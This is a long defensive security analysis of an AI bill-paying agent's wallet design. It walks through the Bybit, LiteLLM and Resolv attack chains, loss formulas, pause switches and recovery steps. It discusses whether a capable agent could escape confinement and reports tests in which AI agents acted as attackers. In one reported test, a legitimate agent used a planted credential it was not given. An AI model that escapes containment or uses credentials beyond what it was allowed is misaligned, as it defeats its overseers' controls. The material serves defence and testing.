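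The claim is still plausible, because the agent called the transfer tool and might well have called the approval tool just as readily. The researcher also found a warning about bypassing confirmation in AgentKit's code for paying online services, but not in its code for ordinary wallet actions.

The firm can avoid the problem by blocking approvals entirely, because its agent only needs to transfer stablecoins. A trading agent usually needs approvals, so its account should approve only the amount of each trade and cancel anything left over. Alchemy's token cap counts approvals as well as transfers, which rules out an unlimited approval, but a smaller one could still remain after the session ends. Some tokens also accept approvals as signed messages, so an account that blocks the "approve" function must also restrict which messages the session key can sign.

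### Changing prices and faulty code

A cap on the number of tokens limits the loss in dollars only if the price is stable. If the price of ether doubles, an allowance of one ether lets the agent spend twice as much in dollars. The account's code could get the current price from an oracle, a service that publishes outside information on the blockchain. But an attacker who can manipulate the oracle's price can change the limit.

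A spending cap also doesn't control what the account receives in return. An agent that can trade $2,000 a day could spend it all on a worthless token that the attacker created. A list of permitted tokens and a minimum return for each trade would help. The firm's agent avoids this problem by paying suppliers in one stablecoin, as long as the stablecoin keeps its value.

A mistake in the account's code can disable every limit in it, and an attacker who finds the mistake can use it against everyone with the same code. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* lists an integer underflow in AP2's budget code, a type of error in which subtracting too much from a small number can produce a huge one. A similar error in a smart account could make an exhausted allowance practically unlimited. The firm should therefore keep only $5,000 in the operating wallet even if it trusts the account's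 code, because an attacker can't take more than the wallet contains.

### Who can change the limits?

The limits apply to the session key but not to the owner's key, which can be used to change or remove them. Alchemy's smart accounts use EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an ordinary account run contract code. Anyone with the account's original private key still has full control, so the firm has to protect that key as carefully as the treasury's key.

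A session key may also be able to change its own limits. Alchemy's "root" permission, which Alchemy describes as very dangerous, gives the session key full access. Another permission lets the key call chosen functions of the account itself. If one of those functions can add session keys, an attacker could use it to create a key with no limits.

Adding a supplier can raise the total at risk, even if the change looks harmless. If each of the 20 suppliers has a separate budget of $1,000 a month, the agent can spend up to $20,000 a month, and every new supplier adds another $1,000. Dakota, a payments company, therefore lets a customer add a payee to an agent's mandate only if the mandate also caps the total amount or number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. The customer can always remove a payee.

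The firm could treat other changes the same way. Its smart account could lower a limit immediately but wait 24 hours before raising one or adding a supplier. If an attacker stole the owner's key and added their own address as a supplier, the finance staff would have a day to notice and cancel the change. The account's code has to enforce the delay, and the delay has to cover changes to that code. The delay can't protect an EIP-7702 account from its original key, which can send an ordinary transaction without running the code.

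## Through which shared parts does a compromise spread?

Parts of a payment system that look separate often depend on the same staff, administrator accounts or software. Attackers exploited this in three incidents: the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and the March 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, a program that connects agents to language models, and Resolv, which issues a stablecoin. The Bybit and Resolv thefts involved no AI agent. Many agents use LiteLLM, but its attackers did not have to manipulate a model.

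### The website that Bybit's approvers shared

Bybit kept ether in a smart account that paid out only after several approvers had signed. They signed with hardware devices but all read the transactions on one website, run by the wallet company Safe. Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack* relays a timeline from Sygnia, a security company that investigated the theft, and other analysts have described the later steps.

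1. In early February, a developer at Safe downloaded a malicious project that posed as a stock-investment simulator. This gave the attackers access to the developer's workstation.
2. From there they stole session tokens for Safe's account at AWS. These are temporary credentials that a user receives after logging in, so the attackers did not have to pass the login checks themselves. They stayed in the account from 5 to 17 February and worked during the developer's usual hours to avoid notice.
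3. On 19 February, they changed the code that Safe's website runs in visitors' browsers. The site behaved normally until Bybit prepared a transaction.
4. On 21 February, Bybit's approvers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer. The website displayed that transfer but sent a different transaction to their hardware devices. By signing it, they replaced the smart account's code with the attackers' version.
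5. The attackers took about 400,000 ether and removed their code from the website.

The attackers therefore first compromised a computer at another company, then used the stolen session to reach the website. Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe's infrastructure and found no break-in at Bybit, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Safe confirmed this, which makes the finding more credible because it implicates Safe's own systems. This evidence contradicts Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), which suggested on the day of the theft that attackers had compromised several approvers' devices.

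Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that investigators had recovered and frozen $40 million, less than 3% of the total stolen from Bybit.

Bybit lacked an independent check of the transaction. According to BlockSec, a blockchain security company, the devices received the real transaction while the website showed a false one. A separate program could have decoded the real transaction and shown that it replaced the account's code. More approvers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same page. A compulsory delay before any change to the account's code would also have given Bybit a chance to notice.

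Safe had not divided control over its website either, so an attacker with one developer's stolen session could change the site, which customers used to move billions of dollars. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have stopped the attack earlier.

### The scanner that could read LiteLLM's passwords

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface. It does much the same job as an API router, but customers can run it on their own machines. It needs their API keys for the model providers, and the same machine may hold other credentials.

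The attack reached those machines through a chain of software suppliers.

1. Attackers stole an access token from the code repository of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Akamai (2026) says they did this through a misconfigured automatic workflow, about three weeks before using the token on 19 March. They then tampered with Trivy.
2. LiteLLM's deployment pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to use, and it ran a compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.
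3. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They did not change the project's source code.
4. On machines that installed these versions, the malware collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to other computers. It sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that does not belong to LiteLLM.

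LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) at first suggested that somebody had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), later traced the stolen credentials to the compromised scanner. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same cause.

The scale is less certain. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) relays a count of 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes the malicious versions were reportedly available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital (2026) lists the upload and PyPI's quarantine almost three hours apart. If the longer period is right, the count may be too low. The count also does not equal the number of victims, because automated systems can download a package repeatedly and some machines hold nothing worth stealing.

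LiteLLM's accounts of the incident give no figure for money lost. Google (2026) describes a group that stole credentials through compromised packages and tried to move from AI software into victims' wider networks. The group sold what it stole or worked with extortion gangs, so the losses may appear far from the original theft.

Running the scanner in an environment without publishing credentials would have stopped this route into LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff describe plans to split the pipeline into four isolated environments, two for different kinds of test, one for security scans and one for publishing.

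Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image escaped the compromise because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies. The firm in the example should also run any gateway in its own container, with a model provider's key but no wallet or accounting credentials. Malware in the gateway could still read invoices and alter the model's replies, but it could not copy either wallet's key.

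### Resolv's key and the contract without a limit

Resolv issues USR, a token meant to be worth one dollar. Customers deposited other stablecoins, and a program on Resolv's servers set how many USR to create in return. Halborn's *Explained* (2026) notes that the blockchain contract created whatever amount the program set, without comparing it with the deposit.

Index.vn's *How Resolv Lost $25 Million* (2026) quotes Resolv's account of the attack. The attackers first obtained a contractor's credential for GitHub, where Resolv kept its source code. They got it by compromising another project the contractor had contributed to. They then added a malicious workflow to Resolv's repository and used it to extract credentials for Resolv's cloud account.

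The attackers explored the cloud account for several days. Existing controls blocked several attempts to gain signing authority, but the attackers then found a role that could edit the signing key's access policy and used it to give themselves permission to sign.

CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis* (2026) identifies the key service as Amazon's KMS. Attackers who could edit the key's policy did not need to copy the key, although some accounts describe a stolen private key.

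On 22 March, the attackers deposited $100,000 and created 50 million USR, about 500 times what the deposit should have produced. They later created another 30 million. Resolv put the loss at about $25 million, and CertiK put it at $26.8 million.

The contract did not limit each request based on the deposit, so a valid signature was enough to create 50 million tokens. Rekt's *Resolv Labs*, by an anonymous author, says auditors had reviewed the contracts 18 times. The contracts worked as designed, so the danger came from what the design allowed someone with the key to do.

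Resolv also needed to separate its deployment pipeline from the administration of its key. Credentials taken from the pipeline should not have led to a role that could change who was allowed to sign.

### Three hours to stop the attack

Rekt reports that Resolv needed several signatures to pause its contracts and took about three hours to collect them, which partly explains its slow response. Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv’s $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack* (2026) gives most of the times below, all in UTC.

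| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:21 | The attackers create 50 million USR |
| 03:41 | They create another 30 million |
| 05:15 | They are still active in Resolv's cloud account |
| 05:16 | Resolv pauses the contracts that have a pause function |
| 05:30 | Resolv cancels the stolen credentials |

Index.vn reports that monitoring flagged the first suspicious transaction within about an hour, so a quick pause could have prevented the second. Rekt cites an estimate by QuillAudits, a security company, that an automatic pause could have cut the loss to about $8 million.

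Requiring several signatures makes sense for moving money or raising a limit, but requiring them for an emergency stop is dangerous. The firm should let any one of its finance staff, or a monitoring program, pause payments, and require two people to restart them. An attacker could then cause a nuisance by pausing payments to the paper merchant, but could not use the pause to steal.

The damage also spread to lenders that did not share Resolv's cloud account. Their markets used a fixed price for USR-based tokens and kept valuing them at about a dollar after the real price collapsed. Rekt reports that automatic programs supplied about $6.2 million to these markets, where borrowers could take the money in exchange for nearly worthless collateral. An agent could make a similar mistake if its trading program and policy engine used the same price source, because both would accept the wrong price.

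### Separate administrators and staff devices

None of these attacks began with a suspicious payment request, so a check on payments would have given no early warning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) presents this limit as a theorem: a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another layer.

Real attacks often cross layers, so a control at one layer may stop an attack that began at another. LiteLLM's malware had to send the credentials it stole over the network, so a rule that let the gateway contact only its model providers could have blocked it. Such rules are not enough by themselves, since Resolv's attackers extracted credentials without triggering its alerts for outgoing traffic.

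The firm can limit an administrator's reach by putting the orchestrator, policy engine and signer in separate cloud accounts. A role in one account then has no power in another unless somebody grants it. The accounts also need different administrators. If a master account can override the separate accounts, the firm should keep the master account's login offline for emergencies.

Requiring two people to make a change adds protection within each account. One employee proposes an exact change, such as a new version of the signer or a new entry in its key's access policy. Another employee reads the change on a different computer and approves its hash. The system applies the change only if it has both approvals, and changing this rule also takes two people. The rule has to cover every route to the signer, including emergency repairs, because an attacker can use any route it leaves out.

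Two approvals don't help much if an attacker can deceive both people. Runtime Verification's *Kelp DAO audit passed, $292M left anyway* (2026) attributes a $285 million theft from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, to attackers who spent several weeks manipulating the people who signed Drift's transactions. Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025) recommends delays and narrow permissions as well as multiple signatures, so that a contract can survive the theft of a key.

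Staff devices need a similar separation. An employee who can update the signer should do so from a computer used for nothing else. Safe's developer ran an unfamiliar project on a machine with access to the company's cloud account, and that one mistake exposed both. Short login sessions give a thief less time, but malware that stays on the computer can steal the next session too. A separate computer avoids this problem unless the employee also tests downloaded software on it.

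Contractors should have access only to the code they work on. They also shouldn't be able to change the deployment pipeline alone, because a workflow in it may be able to read credentials that its author cannot.

### Safer packages and pipelines

The simplest defence against a malicious update is to pin each package, which means specifying its exact version and preferably the hash of its files. The firm's system then won't automatically install a new version that an attacker publishes. In the analysis Willison cites, 88% of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had not pinned it in a way that would have kept out the malicious versions.

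Pinning also keeps out security fixes, so somebody has to update the pinned versions regularly. LiteLLM plans to wait before adopting new releases so that others have time to find problems. Anyone who had waited even one day would have avoided LiteLLM's own malicious versions, which PyPI removed the same day. A firm that waits could make exceptions for urgent fixes, but an employee should inspect those first.

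Publishing credentials should be short-lived. After attackers also compromised its package, the telephone-services company Telnyx adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which identifies an approved deployment pipeline and issues it a temporary credential, so there is no permanent password for a scanner to find. Malware that runs in the publishing step could still use the temporary credential, so the pipeline's steps also need separate environments.

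Reproducible builds can reveal code that an attacker added between the source and the finished program. They work as follows.

1. The developers remove anything that varies between builds, such as the current time.
2. Two computers under different administrators each build the program from the same reviewed source code.
3. They compare hashes of the results.
4. The firm installs the program only if the hashes match.

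An attacker who controls one of the two build computers can produce a malicious signer, but its hash will not match the other computer's. Comparing the hashes does not detect malicious source code, or a compromised compiler or package that both computers use.

After the attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code and found no discrepancies. Making the same comparison before installation would have exposed the malicious releases, because they contained code that was not in the repository.

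LiteLLM has also begun signing its container images so that customers can check who made them. Signing helps only if the rest of the pipeline can't access the signing key. If the scanner could have read that key, the attackers could have signed their malware too.

### Displays and logs outside the attacker's reach

An independent display would have addressed the failure at Bybit. When the firm refills its operating wallet from the treasury, one employee can review the transfer in the wallet provider's software. The other can decode the bytes the signing device received, using another developer's program on a separate computer. Both should see a $5,000 transfer to the operating wallet and no change to the treasury's code or permissions.

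The two displays should not get their description from the same online service. If they do, an attacker who controls that service can show both employees the same false description.

Logs also need to be stored where an attacker cannot change them. Safe said its attackers had tried to erase their traces, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Resolv's attackers removed their own access to its code repository, also to cover their tracks.

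Copies stored outside a compromised server can preserve evidence that attackers remove from the server itself. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* describes snapshots of Safe's website in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A snapshot from 19 February contains the malicious code, and another taken after the theft does not.

The firm can send its logs to a separate cloud account where its ordinary administrators can add entries but not edit or delete them. The signer should log the hash of everything it signs, so that staff can compare these entries with the blockchain. A payment on the blockchain without a matching entry would suggest that somebody has copied the key or bypassed the logging.

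### Recovering without letting the attacker back in

Replacing stolen credentials can fail if the attacker still has access. The blog PipeBreach argues that Trivy's developers did not replace all their credentials at once, and that the attackers still had active sessions during the replacement. An attacker with one working session may be able to read new credentials as they appear. This plausibly explains how the attackers returned weeks after the initial theft, though it is one person's reconstruction.

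New credentials are no safer if the firm puts them on a machine that is still infected. NHS Digital warns that the malware in LiteLLM could survive a restart and ran whenever a Python program started in the same environment, even if that program did not use LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs advises treating every credential on an affected machine as stolen, and checking what else the attackers did there as well as deleting the package.

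If the firm found this malware on its orchestrator, it could recover in this order.

1. One employee pauses payments.
2. An administrator uses a clean computer to disconnect the orchestrator, end every active session and cancel every credential it could reach.
3. If the malware could have copied a wallet key, the firm immediately moves that wallet's money to an account with a new key.
4. The firm rebuilds the orchestrator from versions it has checked, on a new machine.
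5. It issues new credentials, and two people approve the restart.

Attackers may control the usual ways of raising an alarm, so the staff should prepare others in advance. For example, they should keep the phone numbers of the wallet provider and the stablecoin's issuer outside the company's email. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the owner's account closed a public warning about the malicious LiteLLM release, while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch had also reported the problem directly to PyPI, which could quarantine the package without the owner's help.

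### Could a capable agent escape anyway?

The attackers at Bybit and Resolv found paths their victims had overlooked. A capable AI agent might find such paths faster, which strengthens the objection that it can't be confined. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, a shared service broke the separation between agents' runs.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that explicit security rules have three advantages even against capable models. People can see why the system allowed or refused an action. They can check the rules and the software that enforces them against a specification, instead of only trying known attacks. They can also tighten the rules without accidentally permitting something they previously forbade. For example, if a firm lowers its payment cap from $1,000 to $500, a $2,000 payment remains forbidden. Retraining a model to resist one attack doesn't guarantee that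 it will still resist others.

This reply is only partly convincing. All three advantages help people improve a system, but the guarantee about tighter rules depends on the enforcement software working correctly, and a capable agent may find a flaw in that software.

The Resolv incident gives some support to both sides. The access controls blocked several attempts, but the attackers needed only one route to work. They used an existing permission and did not have to break the key service's hardware or forge a signature. Greater skill helps an attacker find a mistake, but the mistake must already exist.

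Smaller systems have fewer places for mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each permission independently has a 0.5% chance of containing an error that lets an agent escape. A signer with 10 permissions then has about a 5% chance of at least one such error, while a general-purpose platform with 1,000 permissions has a more than 99% chance. An agent's escape from a large platform is therefore weak evidence that it could defeat a small signer on a separate machine, although a very capable agent could also exploit unknown flaws in the operating system or hardware.

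The firm can avoid relying on that signer for the treasury. Two employees hold the necessary key shares offline, so the agent would have to deceive them or compromise their devices. They should base each refill decision on the blockchain and the firm's own accounts, using computers the agent cannot reach, and ignore any explanation the agent supplies.

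## How much is lost when each part is compromised?

For direct transfers, the firm can calculate the most an attacker could take. This maximum depends on the wallet's balance (B), the spending cap (C), the time between cap resets (w), and the time from the first fraudulent payment until the firm revokes the attacker's access (T).

Maximum loss = the smaller of B and C × (⌈T/w⌉ + 1)

The symbols ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.

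The operating wallet holds $5,000. A 36-hour response time can span three calendar days, so a $2,000 daily limit would let an attacker take up to $2,000 × 3 = $6,000. That is more than the wallet holds, so the limit would not reduce the maximum loss. If the firm lowers the limit to $1,000 a day, the maximum loss falls to $3,000.

Thirty-six hours can touch three calendar days. An attacker could take $1,000 at 11 p.m. on Monday, $1,000 on Tuesday and $1,000 just after midnight on Wednesday, before the firm revokes access at 11 a.m. The extra window in the formula covers this case. MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions* describes an allowance that resets at the start of each period, and Safe gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 USDC every day. Cobo, a custody company, instead counts spending over the 24 hours up to each payment. With that kind of cap, the attacker could take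 only $2,000 in 36 hours.

The formula assumes that something outside the attacker's control enforces the cap, that the firm does not refill the wallet during the attack, and that nothing the attacker obtained earlier still works after revocation. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, a study of emergency powers on blockchains by Elem and Talmon (2026), describes a November 2025 case in which the last assumption failed. Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's addresses within two hours, but the thief used signed approvals to move money through another address, and 78.5% of the funds were lost. If the attacker has such a token approval, only the balance limits the loss.

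### The loss from each part

The table assumes the firm has fully divided its system. The operating wallet is a smart account whose code allows payments only to the 20 suppliers, up to $1,000 a day. The signer holds a session key. The account administrator, who can change the account's rules, keeps the owner's key elsewhere. The treasury has its own keys, and two employees must approve each refill. In every row, the attacker has 36 hours.

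| Part | What the attacker gains | Maximum loss | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Control of the payments it proposes | $3,000, to suppliers | Pausing payments, then removing the malicious text or replacing the model |
| Router | Confidential invoices, and the power to rewrite proposals | $3,000, to suppliers | Cancelling the router's credential and connecting directly to the model provider |
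| Orchestrator | All the agent's tools, and any payment request | $3,000, to suppliers | Cancelling its logins to the broker and policy engine, then rebuilding it |
| Secret broker | The email and accounting credentials | $3,000, to suppliers, through false records | Cancelling each credential at the service that issued it |
| Policy engine | Approval of any transaction | $3,000, to suppliers | Cancelling its credential for the signer |
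| Signer | Use of the session key, and perhaps a copy | $3,000, to suppliers | Revoking the session key in the smart account |
| Account administrator | Control of the cap and the supplier list | $5,000, to anyone | Cancelling the changes and replacing the owner's key |
| Deployment pipeline | New code for the orchestrator, policy engine and signer | $3,000, to suppliers | Disabling the pipeline, revoking the session key and reinstalling checked versions |

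Seven rows have the same maximum because the smart account applies the final limit, and none of those seven parts can change it, though the administrator can. A 24-hour delay on rule changes would not help, because the firm takes 36 hours to respond. It would help if the firm responded within 24 hours and somebody other than the administrator had a key that can cancel a change.

If the policy engine also requires a matching purchase order and delivery record, an attacker who controls the model or the router can do little more than get genuine bills paid early, but one who controls the policy engine or the signer can skip that check and still take $3,000.

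The table counts only payments from the firm's wallets, so the secret broker's row is the least complete. Someone with the firm's email credential can read its correspondence and may be able to reset passwords elsewhere. The damage is also hard to estimate when an employee has pasted a key into a chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* notes that chat systems are designed to retain and retrieve text, so copies of the key can remain in several places.

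### Changing the design

If the cap and the supplier list exist only in the policy engine, an attacker who controls it can approve a single transfer of $5,000 to any address. An attacker who controls the signer can do the same. If that signer also holds the treasury's key, and the treasury has no limit of its own, compromising the signer exposes all $100,000.

A compromised model can still lose at most $3,000 in each of these designs, because an uncompromised policy engine checks its proposals. A firm that tests its system only with malicious invoices would therefore see no difference between a design that risks $3,000 and one that risks $100,000.

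*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends putting hard limits, such as caps and lists of approved recipients, as close to the wallet as possible. According to Coinbase's *Spend Permissions*, a contract on the blockchain enforces the limits in a spend permission, while Coinbase's own TEEs enforce those in its wallet policies. A spend permission would therefore still hold if an attacker took over the TEEs. But it limits only the spender, the token, the amount and the period, so a thief who controlled the spender could send the allowance to anyone.

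A supplier list limits who can receive the money. With a cap but no list, the firm can still lose at most $3,000, but it is much less likely to recover any of it, because a stranger will send no later invoices from which the firm could deduct the loss.

Delegation can also let agents spend more than the cap. Suppose the firm's agent has spent $900 of its $1,000 and hands a task to a second agent with a fresh allowance of $1,000. Together they can spend another $1,100, which brings the total to $2,000. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that delegation cannot increase the blast radius if each new agent inherits a budget no larger than its parent's and everything the parent has already spent counts against that budget.

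### Detecting an attack and revoking access

The response time T includes the time to notice a bad payment, decide what to do, and wait for the revocation to take effect. Noticing often takes the longest. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, based on the security company's 2025 investigations, gives a median dwell time (how long an attacker is inside a system before anyone detects them) of 14 days, up from 11.

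If the firm took 14 days to respond, the second figure in the formula would be $15,000, so the attacker could empty the operating wallet. A $1,000 daily cap reduces the maximum loss only if the firm responds within three days. This is a strong reason to keep the balance small, because the balance limits the loss however long the attack lasts.

Mandiant's figure may be too pessimistic for payments, because the formula measures time from the first theft, not from the break-in. A payment to a stranger appears on the blockchain within seconds, and a program that compares the blockchain with the firm's records could report it immediately. An inflated payment to a real supplier, however, might go unnoticed until somebody checks the month's accounts.

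Faster detection eventually stops reducing the loss. Even if the firm responds within an hour, an attacker who strikes just before midnight can spend the daily cap twice, or $2,000. To reduce the loss further, the firm has to lower the cap or use a rolling total.

Once the firm detects an attack, it has to revoke the credential the attacker holds, because cancelling the orchestrator's login doesn't disable a session key that the attacker has already copied. The firm should also keep some ether in a separate account to pay the fee for revoking permissions, in case the attacker has used up the ether in the smart account.

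Many organisations never revoke leaked credentials. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, reports that 64% of the valid ones it found in 2022 still worked four years later. It says teams avoid replacing secrets because they fear interrupting their services. A firm that has never replaced a key is likely to hesitate during an attack for the same reason, which makes T longer.

### Who can stop the payments

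An emergency stop gives the firm time to find out which part the attacker controls. Its speed depends largely on how many people have to agree to it. Elem and Talmon examined 52 blockchain interventions, most of them in response to thefts.

| Who could intervene | Typical time to contain the incident | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of keyholders | About 30 minutes | 38 |
| A committee with delegated powers | 60 to 90 minutes | 9 |
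| A vote of the community | Days to weeks | 5 |

A faster response did not guarantee success. The committees had a higher containment rate than the keyholders (54.4% compared with 38.0%), but nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the groups dealt with different kinds of incident.

At Liqwid, a lending service, one signature from the core team can activate a "kill switch" within 5 to 15 minutes, and a separate group can pause the market with several signatures. The single signature is faster but requires more trust in whoever holds it. The firm can accept this because the switch only stops payments.

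The pause switch must work without the part it is meant to stop. If the switch is a function of the policy engine, an attacker who controls the engine can ignore it. The firm therefore needs one switch in the signer, which works at once, and another in the smart account, which still works if the attacker has copied the session key. At least two employees should be able to use each switch, so that one person's absence does not delay the response.

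Emergency powers can also expire. When attackers exploited Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2025, its team could pause some newer pools of funds. In older pools, the power to pause had expired by design, and the attack succeeded.

### Testing the table

The figures in the table are predictions until somebody tries to exceed them. One simple test is to plant a fake key that no legitimate program needs. Any use of the key suggests that an intruder has found it.

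Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested AI agents as attackers against a mock service with a page that leaked a real key. The agent used that key to steal the records in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi removed the page, the agent never succeeded. Replacing the real key on the page with a planted one also prevented every theft, and it let the system detect the attacker and cut it off in 19 of 20 sessions.

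The position of the decoy key seems to matter. In two earlier sessions, the agent ignored decoys elsewhere on the service because it had already found the real key. The firm could put a decoy wallet key in the settings file that used to contain the real one, and watch for transfers from the decoy key's address.

Planted credentials can also catch the firm's own agent. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose the planted one, and the system cut it off. He therefore recommends suspending agents temporarily, such as for the 15 minutes used in his tests. All of these tests used small models and one artificial target, so the detection rate may not apply to more capable attackers.

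Muruaga tested his authorisation system by simulating a compromised model, so the results do not depend on how well a model resists manipulation. He let an agent make its first legitimate tool call, then inserted a known attack call as if the model had obeyed the attacker. In the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks that tried to send data out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the system and in none with it. Attacks that tried to manipulate data or settings succeeded in 90.5% of cases without the system and 12.1% with it. The system does not check the details of each call, so it could not distinguish a $400 payment from a $900 one.

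The firm can run a similar test for each row of the table.

1. An employee builds a copy of the system on a test network, with the same rules and worthless tokens.
2. A tester receives every credential that the chosen part holds.
3. The tester tries to pay a stranger, exceed the cap, grant a token approval and add a supplier. The tester also sends several payments at once, to check that simultaneous requests cannot exceed the cap.
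4. The tester saves any access tokens and signed transactions obtained along the way.
5. A second employee revokes the tester's access, and the tester tries everything again with the saved material.

If the tester moves more money than the table predicts, the firm has missed a path between two parts. If a saved transaction still works after step 5, the revocation was incomplete.

The firm can also run the fifth step as a timed drill, from the first alert to the first refused payment. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, an automatic system refused the attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds of the login that triggered the alert, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This is only one measurement, and a process that needs a person will take far longer. The firm should hold some drills at a weekend without the usual administrator, because its 36-hour estimate has to cover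 bad days too. Rotating keys regularly during these drills would also show which services stop working, before an attack makes rotation necessary.

### What separation costs

The programs add little delay. Muruaga's authorisation check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle machine. Ghosh's transaction check, which includes a simulation, took a median of 163 milliseconds. Ghosh's check also increased the network fee, by between about $0.10 when fees were low and $3.08 when they were high, with ether at $2,500. The higher amount is less than 1% of a $400 payment.

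Human review adds much more delay. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar estimates from experience that approving an action takes seconds to minutes and reviewing a change to the agent's tools takes hours. He also warns that keeping lists of permitted destinations up to date becomes a substantial job with many agents. The firm's list of 20 suppliers should take much less work.

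Refused payments are a more serious drawback. Ghosh ran 200 harmless transactions through his system in five sessions. The system passed 183 and correctly refused four that would have failed anyway. It wrongly refused the other 13, nine of them because ordinary trading costs had used up the session's loss budget. In Muruaga's tests, his protections reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. A bill-paying agent has simpler tasks, but its spending cap would still block some legitimate payments. With a limit of $1,000 a day, the agent can pay only two of three $400 invoices on the same day, so the third supplier has to wait.

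More parts also mean more outages. Suppose a payment needs five services, and each is available 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. All five are available about 99.5% of the time, so the expected outage rises from about 9 hours a year with one service to 44 with five. These figures are illustrative, and none of the experiments above measured outages. For the firm, a late payment costs less than a stolen one. But a trading agent could lose money during an outage if it could not sell a falling asset.

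### What a small firm should do first

A small firm can get most of the protection from a few changes. The table shows the most that an attacker who controls the agent could take from a firm that starts with both keys in the agent's settings file and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Maximum loss |
|---|---|
| None | $100,000, to anyone |
| Move the treasury key out of the agent's reach | $5,000, to anyone |
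| Use a smart account with a cap of $1,000 a day | $3,000, to anyone |
| Add a supplier list to the account's rules | $3,000, to suppliers |
| Detect and stop an attack within an hour | $2,000, to suppliers |

Moving the treasury key comes first because it removes 95% of the possible loss and adds only some inconvenience at each refill. The firm could instead keep all $100,000 in one smart account and rely on the cap, but an attack that went unnoticed for 14 days could then cost $15,000.

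The smart account comes next. At this point the owner's key must leave the agent's machine, because anyone who has it can remove the account's limits. The agent can keep the session key for now. A thief who copied it could pay only the suppliers, so a separate signer is less urgent than it would be for an ordinary account.

McKerchar begins with different measures, such as sandboxing the agent and keeping credentials out of its context. His main concern is data theft, which a spending cap does not prevent. Once the firm has limited its payments, it should follow his advice, starting with the email and accounting credentials. He suggests putting the three to five most sensitive services behind tools with fixed functions, which a small firm can manage.

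An attested router, threshold signing and a model judge can wait. They make some attacks less likely, but none of them would lower the $2,000 in the last row. Threshold signing becomes more useful if the firm starts keeping much larger sums in a wallet that has to sign at any hour.
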